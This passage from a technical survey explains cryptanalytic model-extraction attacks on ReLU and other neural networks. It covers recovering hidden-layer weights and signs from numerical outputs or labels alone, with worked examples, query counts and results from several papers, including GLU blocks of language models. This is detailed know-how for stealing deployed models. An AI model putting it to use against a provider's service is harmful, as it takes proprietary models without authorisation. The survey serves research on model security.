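The researchers tested this on networks with d = 784 inputs and 8 or 32 hidden units, some with random weights and some trained on MNIST. Measuring both matrices takes 2(d + 1) = 1,570 queries per unit, compared with 6,268 for a procedure modelled on Carlini and colleagues' attack. A version that used only one row of the matrix also took 1,570, so the saving comes from how the queries are arranged rather than from the extra outputs.

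In 64-bit arithmetic, the extra rows made little difference to accuracy either. For trained networks, both procedures had a typical error of about 10⁻¹⁰ in the normalised weights and bias. Taking the longest steps that seemed to stay within one linear region reduced this error to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but increased the number of queries to about 55,000 per unit. The extra outputs help more when the target uses lower-precision arithmetic.

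These tests covered only measuring weights at a critical point the attacker had already found. At 1,570 queries per unit, this step would take 50,240 queries for a target with 32 hidden units and ten classes, or about two per parameter. Finding the critical points and recovering the remaining signs would take additional queries.

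## Networks with several hidden layers

A ReLU network with two hidden layers is still piecewise linear, and each unit still creates a crease where it switches. But the creases of second-layer units bend. Take a network with two inputs, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

u₁ = max(0, x₁), u₂ = max(0, x₂), f(x) = max(0, u₁ + 2u₂ − 4)

The second-layer unit switches along the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4 where both inputs are positive. Where x₂ is negative, u₂ is zero and the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 4. Where x₁ is negative, the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 2. The boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit.

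### Why the one-layer method does not simply repeat

An attacker who finds a critical point doesn't know which layer it belongs to. In the example network, slope measurements at (2, 1) give weights in the ratio 1 to 2, but at (4, −1), on the same unit's boundary, they give 1 to 0. A first-layer unit would give the same ratio at both points. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured many critical points and kept the weight vectors that came up more than once. If all N units are equally likely to be hit, somewhat more than N log N random critical points should include at least two for each unit.

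The attacker also has only indirect control over what reaches a deeper unit. The attacker can read a first-layer weight by changing one input. Reading a second-layer weight the same way would require changing one first-layer output while holding the others fixed, which is often impossible. When a first-layer unit is off, it doesn't respond to small changes in the input, so those changes don't reveal the weight on its output. At (4, −1), for example, u₂ is off, which hides its weight of 2. On average, about half the units in a layer are off at any given point.

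Small errors grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' basic method, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They therefore refined each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

Finally, some units switch so rarely that a search seldom finds their critical points. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, found more of these units in networks trained on real images than in networks trained on random data. For networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, recovering the second layer's weights took 135 seconds on average when the networks were trained on random data. It took 496 seconds for one network trained on MNIST digits and 4,650 seconds for another. The number of queries rose less, from 0.9 million to 3.1 million and 4.9 million.

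### Recovering one layer at a time

Carlini and colleagues recover the network one layer at a time, from the first layer to the output, using the layers already recovered to calculate the next layer's inputs. For each hidden layer, they first find every unit's weights up to an unknown scale and sign, called the unit's signature, and then find the signs.

To recover a unit's weights, the attacker moves the input in random directions from a critical point and measures the slope changes. The attacker knows from the layers already recovered how each direction changes the previous layer's outputs, so the measurements form a system of linear equations in the unit's weights. The solution omits the weights on previous units that are off at that point, but other critical points of the same unit omit different weights. If one point gives (1, 3, ?) and another gives (?, 6, 10), doubling the first makes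 the shared weight match, and the full vector is (2, 6, 10). If two points give values for several of the same weights and no scaling makes them all match, the points belong to different units.

In a network with one hidden layer, the attacker can make up for a unit recovered with the wrong sign by adding a linear function to the output. In a deeper network, that function would have to pass through the next layer's ReLUs, so the attacker needs the right sign before moving on to the next layer.

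If the layers get narrower towards the output, the attacker can often find an input that raises or lowers a single unit's value from zero. The output stays the same on the side where the unit is off, which reveals the unit's sign. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. They collect critical points of one unit in the next layer, then check for each combination whether a single set of weights and a bias makes that unit's input zero at all of them. Every combination is tested on the same points, so the number of queries grows linearly with the width, but the computing time doubles with each extra unit. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

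### Up to three hidden layers

Rolnick and Körding had already used the bends to recover weights in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. Their theory covered deeper networks, but their implementation recovered only the first two layers. Carlini and colleagues compared the two methods on small networks:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Weights | Method | Queries | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
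| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | 34 million | failed in ten attempts |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 620 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |

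The newer attack used between about 90 and 310 queries per weight, compared with roughly 30 per parameter for the 128-unit network with one hidden layer. The paper lists 420 parameters for the network with two layers of 20 units, but the network's layer sizes give 620 weights.

Daniely and Granot prove that their algorithm needs only polynomially many queries and polynomial time for many networks with two hidden layers.

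### Finding the signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the exhaustive search with three faster methods. The most general, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point of the target unit and applies a small input change that moves this unit's value by Δ and every other unit's by only about Δ/√d, where d is the layer's width. The ReLU passes the target unit's change to later layers only on the side of the critical point where the unit is active. The other units' changes have a combined length of about Δ, so the total change in the layer's output is about √2 times as large on the active side.

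Later layers can hide this difference at a single point, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. The second method, SOE ("system of equations"), finds a whole layer's signs at once but usually works only in the first few layers. The third method works only for the last hidden layer.

One experiment tested the sign step on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, or about 137 core-hours. The experiment assumed that the attacker already knew every weight up to sign, so it did not show that anyone could extract the whole network.

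The wiggle is much faster than exhaustive search, even for small networks. Foerster and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search for the signs of a 25-unit layer would take about 36 hours, while the wiggle took five seconds. For 30 units, the figures were about two months and 6.5 seconds.

### The weights become the bottleneck

When Foerster and colleagues combined finding the weights and finding their signs in one program, finding the weights took nearly all the time. With their improvements, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time for larger networks.

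The weight step also stopped working in deeper layers. In an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 units, it recovered the second layer in about eight minutes. After 36 hours it had found 6 of the 16 units in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. In a network with three such layers, recovering the third took 19 hours and 44 million queries.

More computing time didn't fix every sign either. The share of correct signs stopped rising after about 15 to 25 critical points per unit. If two units have very similar weights, the attacker can't move one without moving the other, and the vote can favour the wrong sign by a wide margin. Even one wrong sign makes recovery of the next layer fail. Foerster and colleagues proposed using this failure as a test, by running the next layer's recovery in parallel for every combination of the doubtful signs. They found at most ten difficult units per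 layer, which means up to 1,024 parallel runs.

### Too few independent directions

In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found two reasons the weight step fails. The first is rank deficiency. Suppose five units are on in the third layer but only three in the second. Small changes to the input can then move the third layer's outputs in at most three independent directions. The measurements therefore give at most three independent equations for the five weights of a fourth-layer unit, and more queries at the same point don't help.

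The problem gets worse with depth because one earlier layer with too few active units is enough to cause it. If each earlier layer independently has a 60% chance of having enough active units, the chance that all of them do is 36% for two layers and about 5% for six. In the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight units per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique solution.

The attack solves this by combining critical points that are each insufficient. Suppose a unit's true weights are (1, 2, 4). At one point, the first two units of the previous layer always move together, so the attacker learns only that (w₁ + w₂) : w₃ = 3 : 4. At another, the last two move together, giving w₁ : (w₂ + w₃) = 1 : 6. Many weight vectors satisfy either condition, but only multiples of (1, 2, 4) satisfy both. The attack combines two points only when they give more equations than unknowns, because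 points from different units will then almost always contradict each other. Combining points made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable in the MNIST network. The method reuses existing measurements, but its computing time grows faster than the number of points because it compares them in pairs.

### Deeper units that look like shallow ones

The second reason is interference from deeper layers. Critical points of a deeper unit can give matching results, which Carlini and colleagues had considered extremely unlikely. In the example network, (2, 1) and (1, 1.5) are both critical points of the second-layer unit, and both give the ratio 1 to 2. The same first-layer units are on at both points, so the first layer acts as the same linear function, and the deeper unit looks like a first-layer unit with weights (1, 2).

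A further query can expose the mistake. If the unit were in the first layer, its boundary would continue straight to (5, −0.5). The target has no crease there, because the real boundary has turned to x₁ = 4. Liu and colleagues make 100 such checks for each critical point. Some deeper units still pass because the checks miss the bends. The attack therefore also discards candidates that few critical points support or that match many points already identified as deeper.

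In wide networks, two critical points rarely have the same set of active units, which reduces interference. For the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 units, 100,000 critical points produced 189 candidate units with at least three points each, and only three of those candidates came from other layers.

Liu and colleagues also combined the wiggle with SOE. Suppose a layer has eight unknown contributions to the output but the attacker can get only five independent equations. The attacker uses the wiggle to find the three units that are most confidently off, sets their contributions to zero, and solves the equations for the other five. On the 256-unit CIFAR-10 network, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combination got none wrong. As in the original experiment, the researchers assumed the preceding layers were known.

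### Eight layers from start to finish

With these changes, Liu and colleagues extracted two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, using only queries and a desktop processor. Every input in the queries was between −1,000 and 1,000.

| | CIFAR-10 network | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for weights | 718 million | 182 million |
| Queries for signs | 215 million | 114 million |
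| Time for weights | 19 h 18 min | 1 h 43 min |
| Time for signs | 13 min | 4 min |
| Share of inputs unaffected by missing weights | 73% | 75% |
| Largest relative output error on about that share | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Recovering the signs took 23% of the queries for the CIFAR-10 network but only about 1% of the time. In total, both attacks used roughly 40,000 queries per parameter, more than a thousand times as many as Carlini and colleagues needed for a network with one hidden layer.

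The attack recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output in each network. This figure is misleadingly high because about 98% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights are in its first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the third to eighth layers, the attack recovered between 90% and 95% of the weights that can affect the output. Missing even one weight can matter a great deal. In the MNIST network, a single weight in the seventh layer affected 11% of inputs.

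Some missing weights would turn up with more queries, but others are out of reach for this method. Consider a network with one input:

u₁ = max(0, x), u₂ = max(0, x − 3), v = max(0, u₁ + w·u₂ − 1), with w > 0

The unit v switches only at x = 1, where u₂ is off, so w cannot be measured at v's critical point, although it affects the output whenever x is above 3. In tests that assumed perfect recovery of all earlier layers, doubling the number of critical points raised the share of unaffected inputs only from 74.1% to 74.8% for the MNIST network, which had eight weights like w. For a network with 16 units per layer and no such weights, the share rose from 71% to 80%.

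The full attack on that wider network stopped at the seventh layer, where it found only 12 of 16 units and recovered those imprecisely. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier layers, the attack recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in each layer that Foerster and colleagues had failed to recover. The difference suggests that accumulated errors stopped the full attack, and Liu and colleagues name floating-point imprecision as its main limitation.

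### Other activations

The attacks carry over most easily to activations that also have a sharp bend. PReLU returns z for positive inputs and s·z for negative ones, where the slope s is learned in training. Because each unit still creates a crease, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, could recover weights up to sign much as for ReLU. But a PReLU unit never blocks its input completely, so the method that looks for an unchanged output fails and the wiggle becomes less reliable. For ReLU, the change on the positive side is estimated to be about 1.41 times as large as on the negative side. The same estimate gives a ratio of 1.26 for PReLU with s = 0.5.

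Chen and colleagues found the sign and the slope s together by comparing the network's linear functions on either side of a boundary. If s is between 0 and 1, a single unit with output slopes of 6 and 1.5 must have s = 0.25, and its steeper side must be the positive one. They extracted PReLU networks end to end, including some trained on MNIST, in polynomial time and with polynomially many queries. They also found that this kind of weight recovery fails for highly expansive networks, whose hidden layers are much wider than the input.

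Deeper layers can be easier to extract with Leaky ReLU, which has a fixed nonzero slope for negative inputs, than with ReLU. In the deepest hidden layer of the largest synthetic network in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), the attack recovered 51 to 57 units with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. One likely reason is that Leaky ReLU units still pass some signal when their inputs are negative, so they don't remove directions from it. But the advantage didn't hold in every layer and architecture, and the experiment gave the attacker gradients, hidden values and some of the true weights.

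Smooth activations have no creases, so attackers must measure curvature instead. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, did this for a component of many language models. Each hidden unit in such a block multiplies an activated weighted sum, the gate, by a second weighted sum. Curvature gives the direction of the gate's weights but not their sign. For the activation SiLU, the attacker can use

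silu(z) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(z/2)

The first term changes sign with z and the second doesn't, so half the difference between the block's outputs at x and −x is the same for either sign of the gate's weights. The attacker can therefore use it to fit everything except the signs. The average of the two outputs then gives linear equations for the signs.

For blocks from six layers of a Qwen model, the median relative error was below 10⁻⁵ when the target computed in high precision. In four tests on various blocks at lower precision, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%. The researchers sent inputs directly to each block and read its output. No one has shown how to get those values from a complete language model's answers.

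Shi and Fu also cite attacks by other groups on networks with ELU, HardTanh, GELU and ordinary SiLU activations.

### Limits in late 2026

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that the polynomial-time attacks still rely on high-precision targets, typically with 64-bit arithmetic, and on relatively small or simple ReLU networks. They concluded that these attacks don't apply to their own targets, which are larger convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had argued that their method covers convolutional networks without changes, because a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer. In principle, that removes the obstacle of architecture, but size and precision remain obstacles.

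Numerical precision matters because the attacks compare outputs at nearly identical inputs. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, while 64-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. At 16 bits, rounding can erase the output changes that reveal a weight. Abad and colleagues, who tested only networks with one hidden layer, improved weight estimates at 32 bits by using all of a network's outputs. But at lower precision, their check that two points lie in the same linear region became unreliable.

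Width and depth also create different difficulties. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the queries and time needed to find critical points grow linearly with the number of points, but the time needed to combine them grows faster. Computing time therefore limits the attack on wide networks, while interference from deeper layers is the main obstacle in narrow ones. The deepest networks extracted from start to finish remain narrow, including in attacks that use only labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) covers up to six hidden layers of 16 units.

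Like the attacks on networks with one hidden layer, these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any input. Expand-and-Cluster can estimate an unknown width, but the paper demonstrates this mainly on networks with one hidden layer.

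## Rounded scores and label-only answers

A label from c classes carries at most log₂(c) bits of information, or 1 bit for two classes, 2.3 for five and 3.3 for ten. A single score with 16 significant digits, which Amazon's service returned in 2016, can carry about 53. These limits set a minimum number of queries. To determine the Adult network's 2,204 unknowns to 20 binary digits each, an attacker must learn about 44,000 bits. At 2.3 bits per label, that takes at least 19,000 labels, or nearly nine per unknown.

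The real minimum number of queries is higher, because targets rarely return all labels equally often. If 85% of queries return the same label and the other four labels share the rest equally, the average answer carries only 0.91 bits. Random queries also become less informative as the copy improves. Once a five-class copy predicts 98% of the target's labels correctly, another random query adds at most about 0.18 bits.

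### Rounded scores

A provider can also return rounded scores. For a logistic regression, an error of δ in a score p shifts the logit that the attacker calculates by about δ/(p(1−p)). Rounding to four decimals changes a score by at most 0.00005, which shifts the logit by up to about 0.0002 when p is 0.5, but up to about 0.05 when p is 0.001. With two decimals, a score of 0.01 could stand for any logit from −5.3 to −4.2. An attacker can reduce this error by choosing inputs with scores near 0.5, or by sending extra queries so that the errors partly cancel.

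Tramèr and colleagues fitted copies to rounded scores from their softmax regressions. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack's success, and BigML's service already rounded to five. Rounding to three or two decimals weakened the attack, but it still far outperformed their best attack on labels alone. They measured success by comparing predicted labels, so they could have missed small errors in the copies' scores.

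They didn't test rounding on MLPs. In principle, rounding is a greater obstacle to direct recovery of ReLU networks, because this method depends on tiny differences between outputs. In the earlier two-input example, the attacker measured a slope change of 6 by combining three outputs. With a step of 0.0001, the combined difference is 0.0006. If the target rounds its outputs to four decimals, the error in this difference can reach 0.0002. With two decimals, the error can reach 0.02, more than 30 times the difference. A longer step would make the difference larger, but in a network with many hidden units it would also be more likely to cross another unit's boundary.

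### Training on labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can still find a linear classifier's boundary with binary searches. The earlier logistic regression, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, gives a positive label at (0, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). Halving the interval between them 20 times locates the change at x₁ = −0.25 to within a millionth. A similar search from (0, 0) to (0, 1) finds a change at x₂ = 0.5. The logit is zero at both points, so w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b, and the positive label at (0, 0) shows that b is positive. The attack takes about 40 queries instead of the three needed with scores, and it can't recover the scale of w and b, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change any label.

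Tramèr and colleagues tested an older attack by Lowd and Meek that works on this principle. They compared it with three ways of training a copy on labels. The simplest used random queries, and the second used points near the target's decision boundary, found by line search. The third, adaptive retraining, trained a copy on random queries, then repeatedly queried the points where the copy was least certain and retrained it.

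| Target | Attack | Queries on average | Queries per unknown | Agreement | Queries with full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adaptive retraining | 827 | 20 | over 99% | 41 |
| Logistic regression | Lowd and Meek | 2,050 | 50 | not stated | 41 |
| Softmax regression | Retraining | 26,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | 260 |
| MLP, 20 hidden units | Retraining | 108,200 | 100 | 99.16% on test records, 98.24% on uniform inputs | 5,410 |

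On logistic regression, adaptive retraining beat Lowd and Meek's attack when the query budget was small, but Lowd and Meek's attack was the most efficient once the budget allowed a line search for every feature. On softmax regression, adaptive retraining was the best strategy. Line searches did no better than random queries, possibly because the attacker had to divide the searches among several class boundaries.

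The MLP copies were less accurate than the softmax copies at the same number of queries per unknown. (The paper labels the two MLP figures as error rates, but they appear to be agreement rates, since 99% error would mean that the copies almost never matched.) With full scores, a twentieth of the queries gave more than 99.9% agreement. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 108,200 queries would have cost $54. Tramèr and colleagues thought a larger budget might improve the copies, but doubted that extraction would then cost less than paying for predictions.

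Neither line searches nor adaptive retraining helped much for the MLPs. Tramèr and colleagues had expected these networks to be harder to extract because they have more parameters and non-linear decision boundaries, so an accurate copy may require many points close to a boundary. This explains the larger budget, but not why choosing points near the boundary helped so little. Adaptive retraining was the best strategy for another model with a curved boundary, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, where 2,050 queries on average gave more than 99% agreement.

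The contrast may arise because fitting a support vector machine is a convex problem. In adaptive retraining, the attacker chooses queries from the copy's decision boundary. If the fit ends at a poor solution, the boundary and the queries are both in the wrong place. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Finding hidden units from bends in the boundary

An attacker can also recover a ReLU network from labels without training a copy. With one output, the label changes where the output is zero, so the attacker knows the output's exact value at any point on the decision boundary. With several classes, the attacker knows that two logits are equal there. The boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where a hidden unit switches on or off or where three or more classes meet.

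Take a target with three inputs that returns a positive label when f(x) is above zero:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃) + max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 2

The point (2, −1, 0) lies on the decision boundary, and the first unit switches there. Where this unit is off, the boundary is x₁ = 2, and its normal (the perpendicular direction) is (1, 0, 0). Where it is on, the boundary is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 2, and its normal is (1, 1, 1).

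To measure a normal, the attacker starts just off the boundary and changes one input at a time. If the label changes after a distance αᵢ along input i, the normal is a multiple of (1/α₁, …, 1/α_d). Finding each distance takes a binary search, so a network with 784 inputs needs 784 searches for each normal.

With numerical outputs, the attacker could subtract the slope on one side from the slope on the other to get a multiple of the unit's weights. With labels, the attacker learns the direction of each slope but not its size, and so knows only that the weight vector lies in the plane containing both normals. At (2, −1, 0), this plane consists of all vectors whose second and third entries are equal.

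A second bend from the same unit, at (−1, 2, −1.5), gives another plane. The normals there are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), and they span the vectors whose third entry is twice the first. The only direction in both planes is (1, 2, 2), which matches the first unit's weights. For deeper layers, the attacker first uses the layers already recovered to compute the previous layer's outputs at each bend, much as in the attacks on numerical outputs.

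### From exponential to polynomial time

The 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues was the first to recover ReLU networks with hidden layers from labels alone, but it works only for targets with a single output. They found that the linear functions a network computes under n + 1 particular on-off combinations of its n hidden units contain all the information about the network. Their attack produces many candidate networks, at most one of which is right, and filters out the wrong ones.

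For k hidden layers, the computation takes on the order of n·2^(n²+n+k) steps. With two hidden layers, this is about 17 million steps for four units and 10²³ for eight. Chen and colleagues estimate that the attack needs about d·2ⁿ·log₂(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the chosen precision. This is polynomial in d but exponential in n, although *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* describes the attack as needing polynomially many queries and exponential time. The largest networks Chen and colleagues attacked had four hidden units.

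Carlini and colleagues' attack, also from 2024, handles several classes, and they claim it uses a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computing time. It moves along one flat piece of the decision boundary until the boundary bends, measures the normals on both sides of the bend, and repeats this many times. It then groups the bends by unit and calculates each unit's weights up to scale and sign.

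To find the sign, the attack starts at a bend and walks along the decision boundary in both directions. As in the neuron wiggle, the unit affects later layers more on the side where it is on, so a later unit usually switches sooner there. The direction with the shorter walk gets one vote, and the attack combines votes from many bends. When an earlier unit switches during a walk, the attacker has to measure the new normal before continuing.

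They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and reported recovering all 935,370 parameters. Chen and colleagues' method would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ steps. But *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that the sign step in this experiment used the target's internal values. The program calculated the normals from the true weights and read directly which units had switched. The experiment therefore tested the principle behind the sign step, but not whether an attacker who sees only labels could carry it out.

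Carlini and colleagues later added a complete attack that used only labels. Its target was an untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. They made the weight vectors within each layer orthogonal and adjusted the biases so that each unit was on for about half of the inputs. Both choices make the signs much easier to find.

### Units that almost never switch off

The attack needs at least two bends from each hidden unit. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that finding these bends can take exponentially many queries in deep networks. They call a unit persistent if it is off with probability at most some small ε, and dead if it is on with probability at most ε.

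If a unit is on with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1−p). Ito and colleagues sampled a million bends from trained networks and found that each unit's share was closely proportional to this probability. A unit that is off for only one input in a million would therefore produce about 1/250,000 as many bends as one that is on half the time.

The researchers trained five networks on MNIST digits and five on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, each with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer. On average, the MNIST networks classified 94.7% of test images correctly and the Fashion-MNIST networks 84.8%. The researchers then fed the networks random Gaussian inputs and recorded, for each layer, how often the most persistent unit was off and how often the most nearly dead unit was on. Both probabilities fell exponentially with depth. Some units never switched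 in the sample, so their probabilities were too small to measure.

Missing a dead unit does little harm, because a copy without it gives the same outputs except on the rare inputs that turn it on. A persistent unit affects almost every output, so if the attacker misses one, the weights measured in the next layer are wrong. Suppose a next-layer unit receives u₁ + 2u₂ + u₃ and the attacker has missed u₃. If u₃ tends to rise by 0.5 whenever u₁ rises by 1, the measured weights will be about 1.5 and 2 instead of 1 and 2.

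Ito and colleagues derived an upper bound on the angle between the true and measured weights, and tested it by leaving out one persistent unit in the ninth layer. The errors in the tenth layer closely matched the bound. They fell as the researchers used more bends, then levelled off, so more queries could not eliminate the remaining error. Wider networks had smaller errors because each unit contributes less, but an attacker can't change the target's width.

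Earlier researchers had noticed persistent units. Carlini and colleagues considered them rare, but the networks they attacked had far fewer layers than the 20-layer networks. Ito and colleagues expect attacks on numerical outputs to face the same problem, since those attacks also need each unit to switch.

The evidence for this exponential growth comes from experiments on one kind of network, not from a proof. It also depends on Gaussian inputs, and an attacker who can choose other inputs might find some that turn a persistent unit off. Making the inputs larger may not be enough, because these networks started training with all biases at zero, and in a network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change which units are on.

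### Merging persistent units into the next layer

Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy called cross-layer extraction. While a ReLU unit stays on, it is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so the attacker can recover its effect from bends caused by units in the next layer.

Take a persistent unit u = max(0, x₁ + 100) and a next-layer unit v, which also receives an ordinary output u₂:

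v = max(0, 2u + 3u₂ − 210)

When x₁ is above −100, v equals max(0, 2x₁ + 3u₂ − 10). The attacker can measure the weights 2 and 3 and the constant −10 from v's bends without seeing u switch. The copy gives a different answer only if x₁ is below −100.

If a layer has several persistent units, the attacker can recover only a weighted sum of their weight vectors from a single next-layer unit. Measuring at least as many next-layer units as there are persistent units gives enough sums to reproduce the persistent units' combined effect. The copy must leave out the ReLU on these units because the attacker doesn't know where each one switches.

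Grouping the bends also becomes harder. The attacker now describes each bend by the outputs of two layers, and some of these outputs are linear functions of others, so any two bends can appear to belong to the same unit. Ito and colleagues found that three bends were enough to tell real groups from false ones in networks with 128 or 256 units per layer, and four were enough with 64. If the attacker starts by testing every group of three, the number of tests grows with the cube of the number of bends.

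The method was tested on the fourth layer of three MNIST networks, which had 1, 2 and 13 persistent units. In 30 repetitions on each network, it found the correct number. The recovered combinations matched the true weights to within an angular error of about 10⁻⁸.

The resulting copy does not match the target's output on every input. If the network has n persistent and m dead units, and the rest of the copy is exact, the copy is wrong with probability at most (n + m)ε. With 15 such units and ε = 10⁻⁹, that probability is at most 15 in a billion. This bound holds only for inputs drawn from the distribution used to define ε.

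### Better ways to find the signs

The walking method also has trouble with signs in deep layers, even for units that switch often. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that only about 53% of the method's votes were correct in the third to seventh layers of an eight-layer network. In the eighth layer, only 2.26% of bends produced a vote at all. If the votes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,600 of them for 99% confidence when each has a 53% chance of being right, compared with 58 when the chance is 70%.

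Tang and colleagues reached about 70% in these layers using only the two normals at each bend. On the side where a unit is on, the normal includes an extra multiple of the unit's weights, so it tends to align more closely with those weights. In the three-input example, the first unit's weights are (1, 2, 2). The cosine of the angle between these weights and the normal is 0.33 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.96 for (1, 1, 1), so the attacker correctly picks the second side as the one where the unit is on. In a large network, other units have more influence on both normals, so the attacker must combine many bends.

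They then combined the votes with a system of equations, as Liu and colleagues had done with numerical outputs. This gave the right sign for every hidden unit in two trained networks:

| Images | Inputs | Hidden layers | Correct signs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 192 | Eight of 64 units | 512 of 512 | 2^31.13 (2.4 billion, estimated) |
| MNIST | 64 | Three of 96 units, one of 32 | 320 of 320 | 2^28.71 (440 million, measured) |

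When combined with the same kind of equations and given five times as many bends, the walking method correctly found 469 signs in the first network and 296 in the second. Some of the wrong signs had high confidence, so correcting them by trial and error could take up to 2⁵² guesses for the first and 2⁸² for the second.

These experiments tested only sign recovery. Tang and colleagues assumed the attacker already knew all the earlier layers, and the current layer's weights up to sign. For the CIFAR-10 network, they calculated the normals from the model's parameters and estimated how many queries an attacker would need to measure them.

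### Trained networks recovered from labels alone

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, which Ito, Miura and Todo released in the same month, September 2026, covers every step of the attack. Its sign method also compares the two normals with the unit's weights, after correcting for how earlier layers stretch some directions more than others. The method reuses the bends collected for the weights and needs no further queries. A separate test used error-free weights and bends from an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units. With 50 bends per unit, the method found 506 of the 510 signs in layers two to five, and a further check corrected the other four. The walking method found 337 from the same bends.

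When an attacker recovers weights from labels, many bends in deep layers can lie on a single flat piece of the decision boundary, and the attacker may mistake that piece's normal for a unit's weights. The attack therefore rejects a candidate if it lines up with a measured normal at nearly every bend in its group. It also uses cross-layer extraction to find individual weights that can't be determined from a unit's own bends, like those that Liu and colleagues could not recover from numerical outputs.

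The researchers attacked four trained networks with 784 inputs and 16 units in each hidden layer:

| Images | Hidden layers | Queries | Hidden units recovered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 2^32.31 (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 98.48% |
| MNIST | 6 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 93 of 96 | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 2^32.30 (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 95 of 96 | 99.74% |

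The four missing units were on for at most 1% of inputs. The researchers measured agreement on 100,000 random Gaussian inputs and did not report it for real images. They suggest numerical errors and missing units as possible causes of the remaining disagreement. The first MNIST copy had the lowest agreement even though it wasn't missing any units, so numerical errors are the likelier cause there.

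The label-only attacks used almost all their queries to collect bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend. In total, they used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter for the networks with four hidden layers and 7.5 million for those with six. Liu and colleagues needed about 40,000 per parameter to extract networks with eight narrow layers from numerical outputs. At Google's minimum price from 2016, the label-only attacks would cost about $2.7 million and $53 million, respectively.

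### Whether the cost is still polynomial

No polynomial query limit can hold for every ReLU network, since some networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed need exponentially many queries even when the answers are logits. Carlini and colleagues' claim concerns normally trained networks and assumes that polynomially many queries produce enough bends from every unit that matters. This assumption may hold for fairly shallow networks. Ito and colleagues could identify no persistent units in the four networks they extracted end to end, so the experiment didn't test the remedy for such units.

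In deep networks, the claim probably fails if the attacker wants the exact parameters of every unit. If the probability that a unit switches keeps falling exponentially with depth, the attacker's chance of finding its bends will too. If a unit never switches off on any input, its own weights may be impossible to recover, but the copy can still match the target's function everywhere.

A polynomial number of queries may still be enough for a weaker goal, a copy that is right except when a persistent or dead unit changes state. With cross-layer extraction, the attacker doesn't have to wait for those rare changes. The attacker must still know the architecture, be free to send any input, and locate the bends precisely enough to recover every layer. Ito and colleagues assume that the bends are measured without error. In practice, rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and it is not yet known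 whether an attacker can control them in deeper networks.
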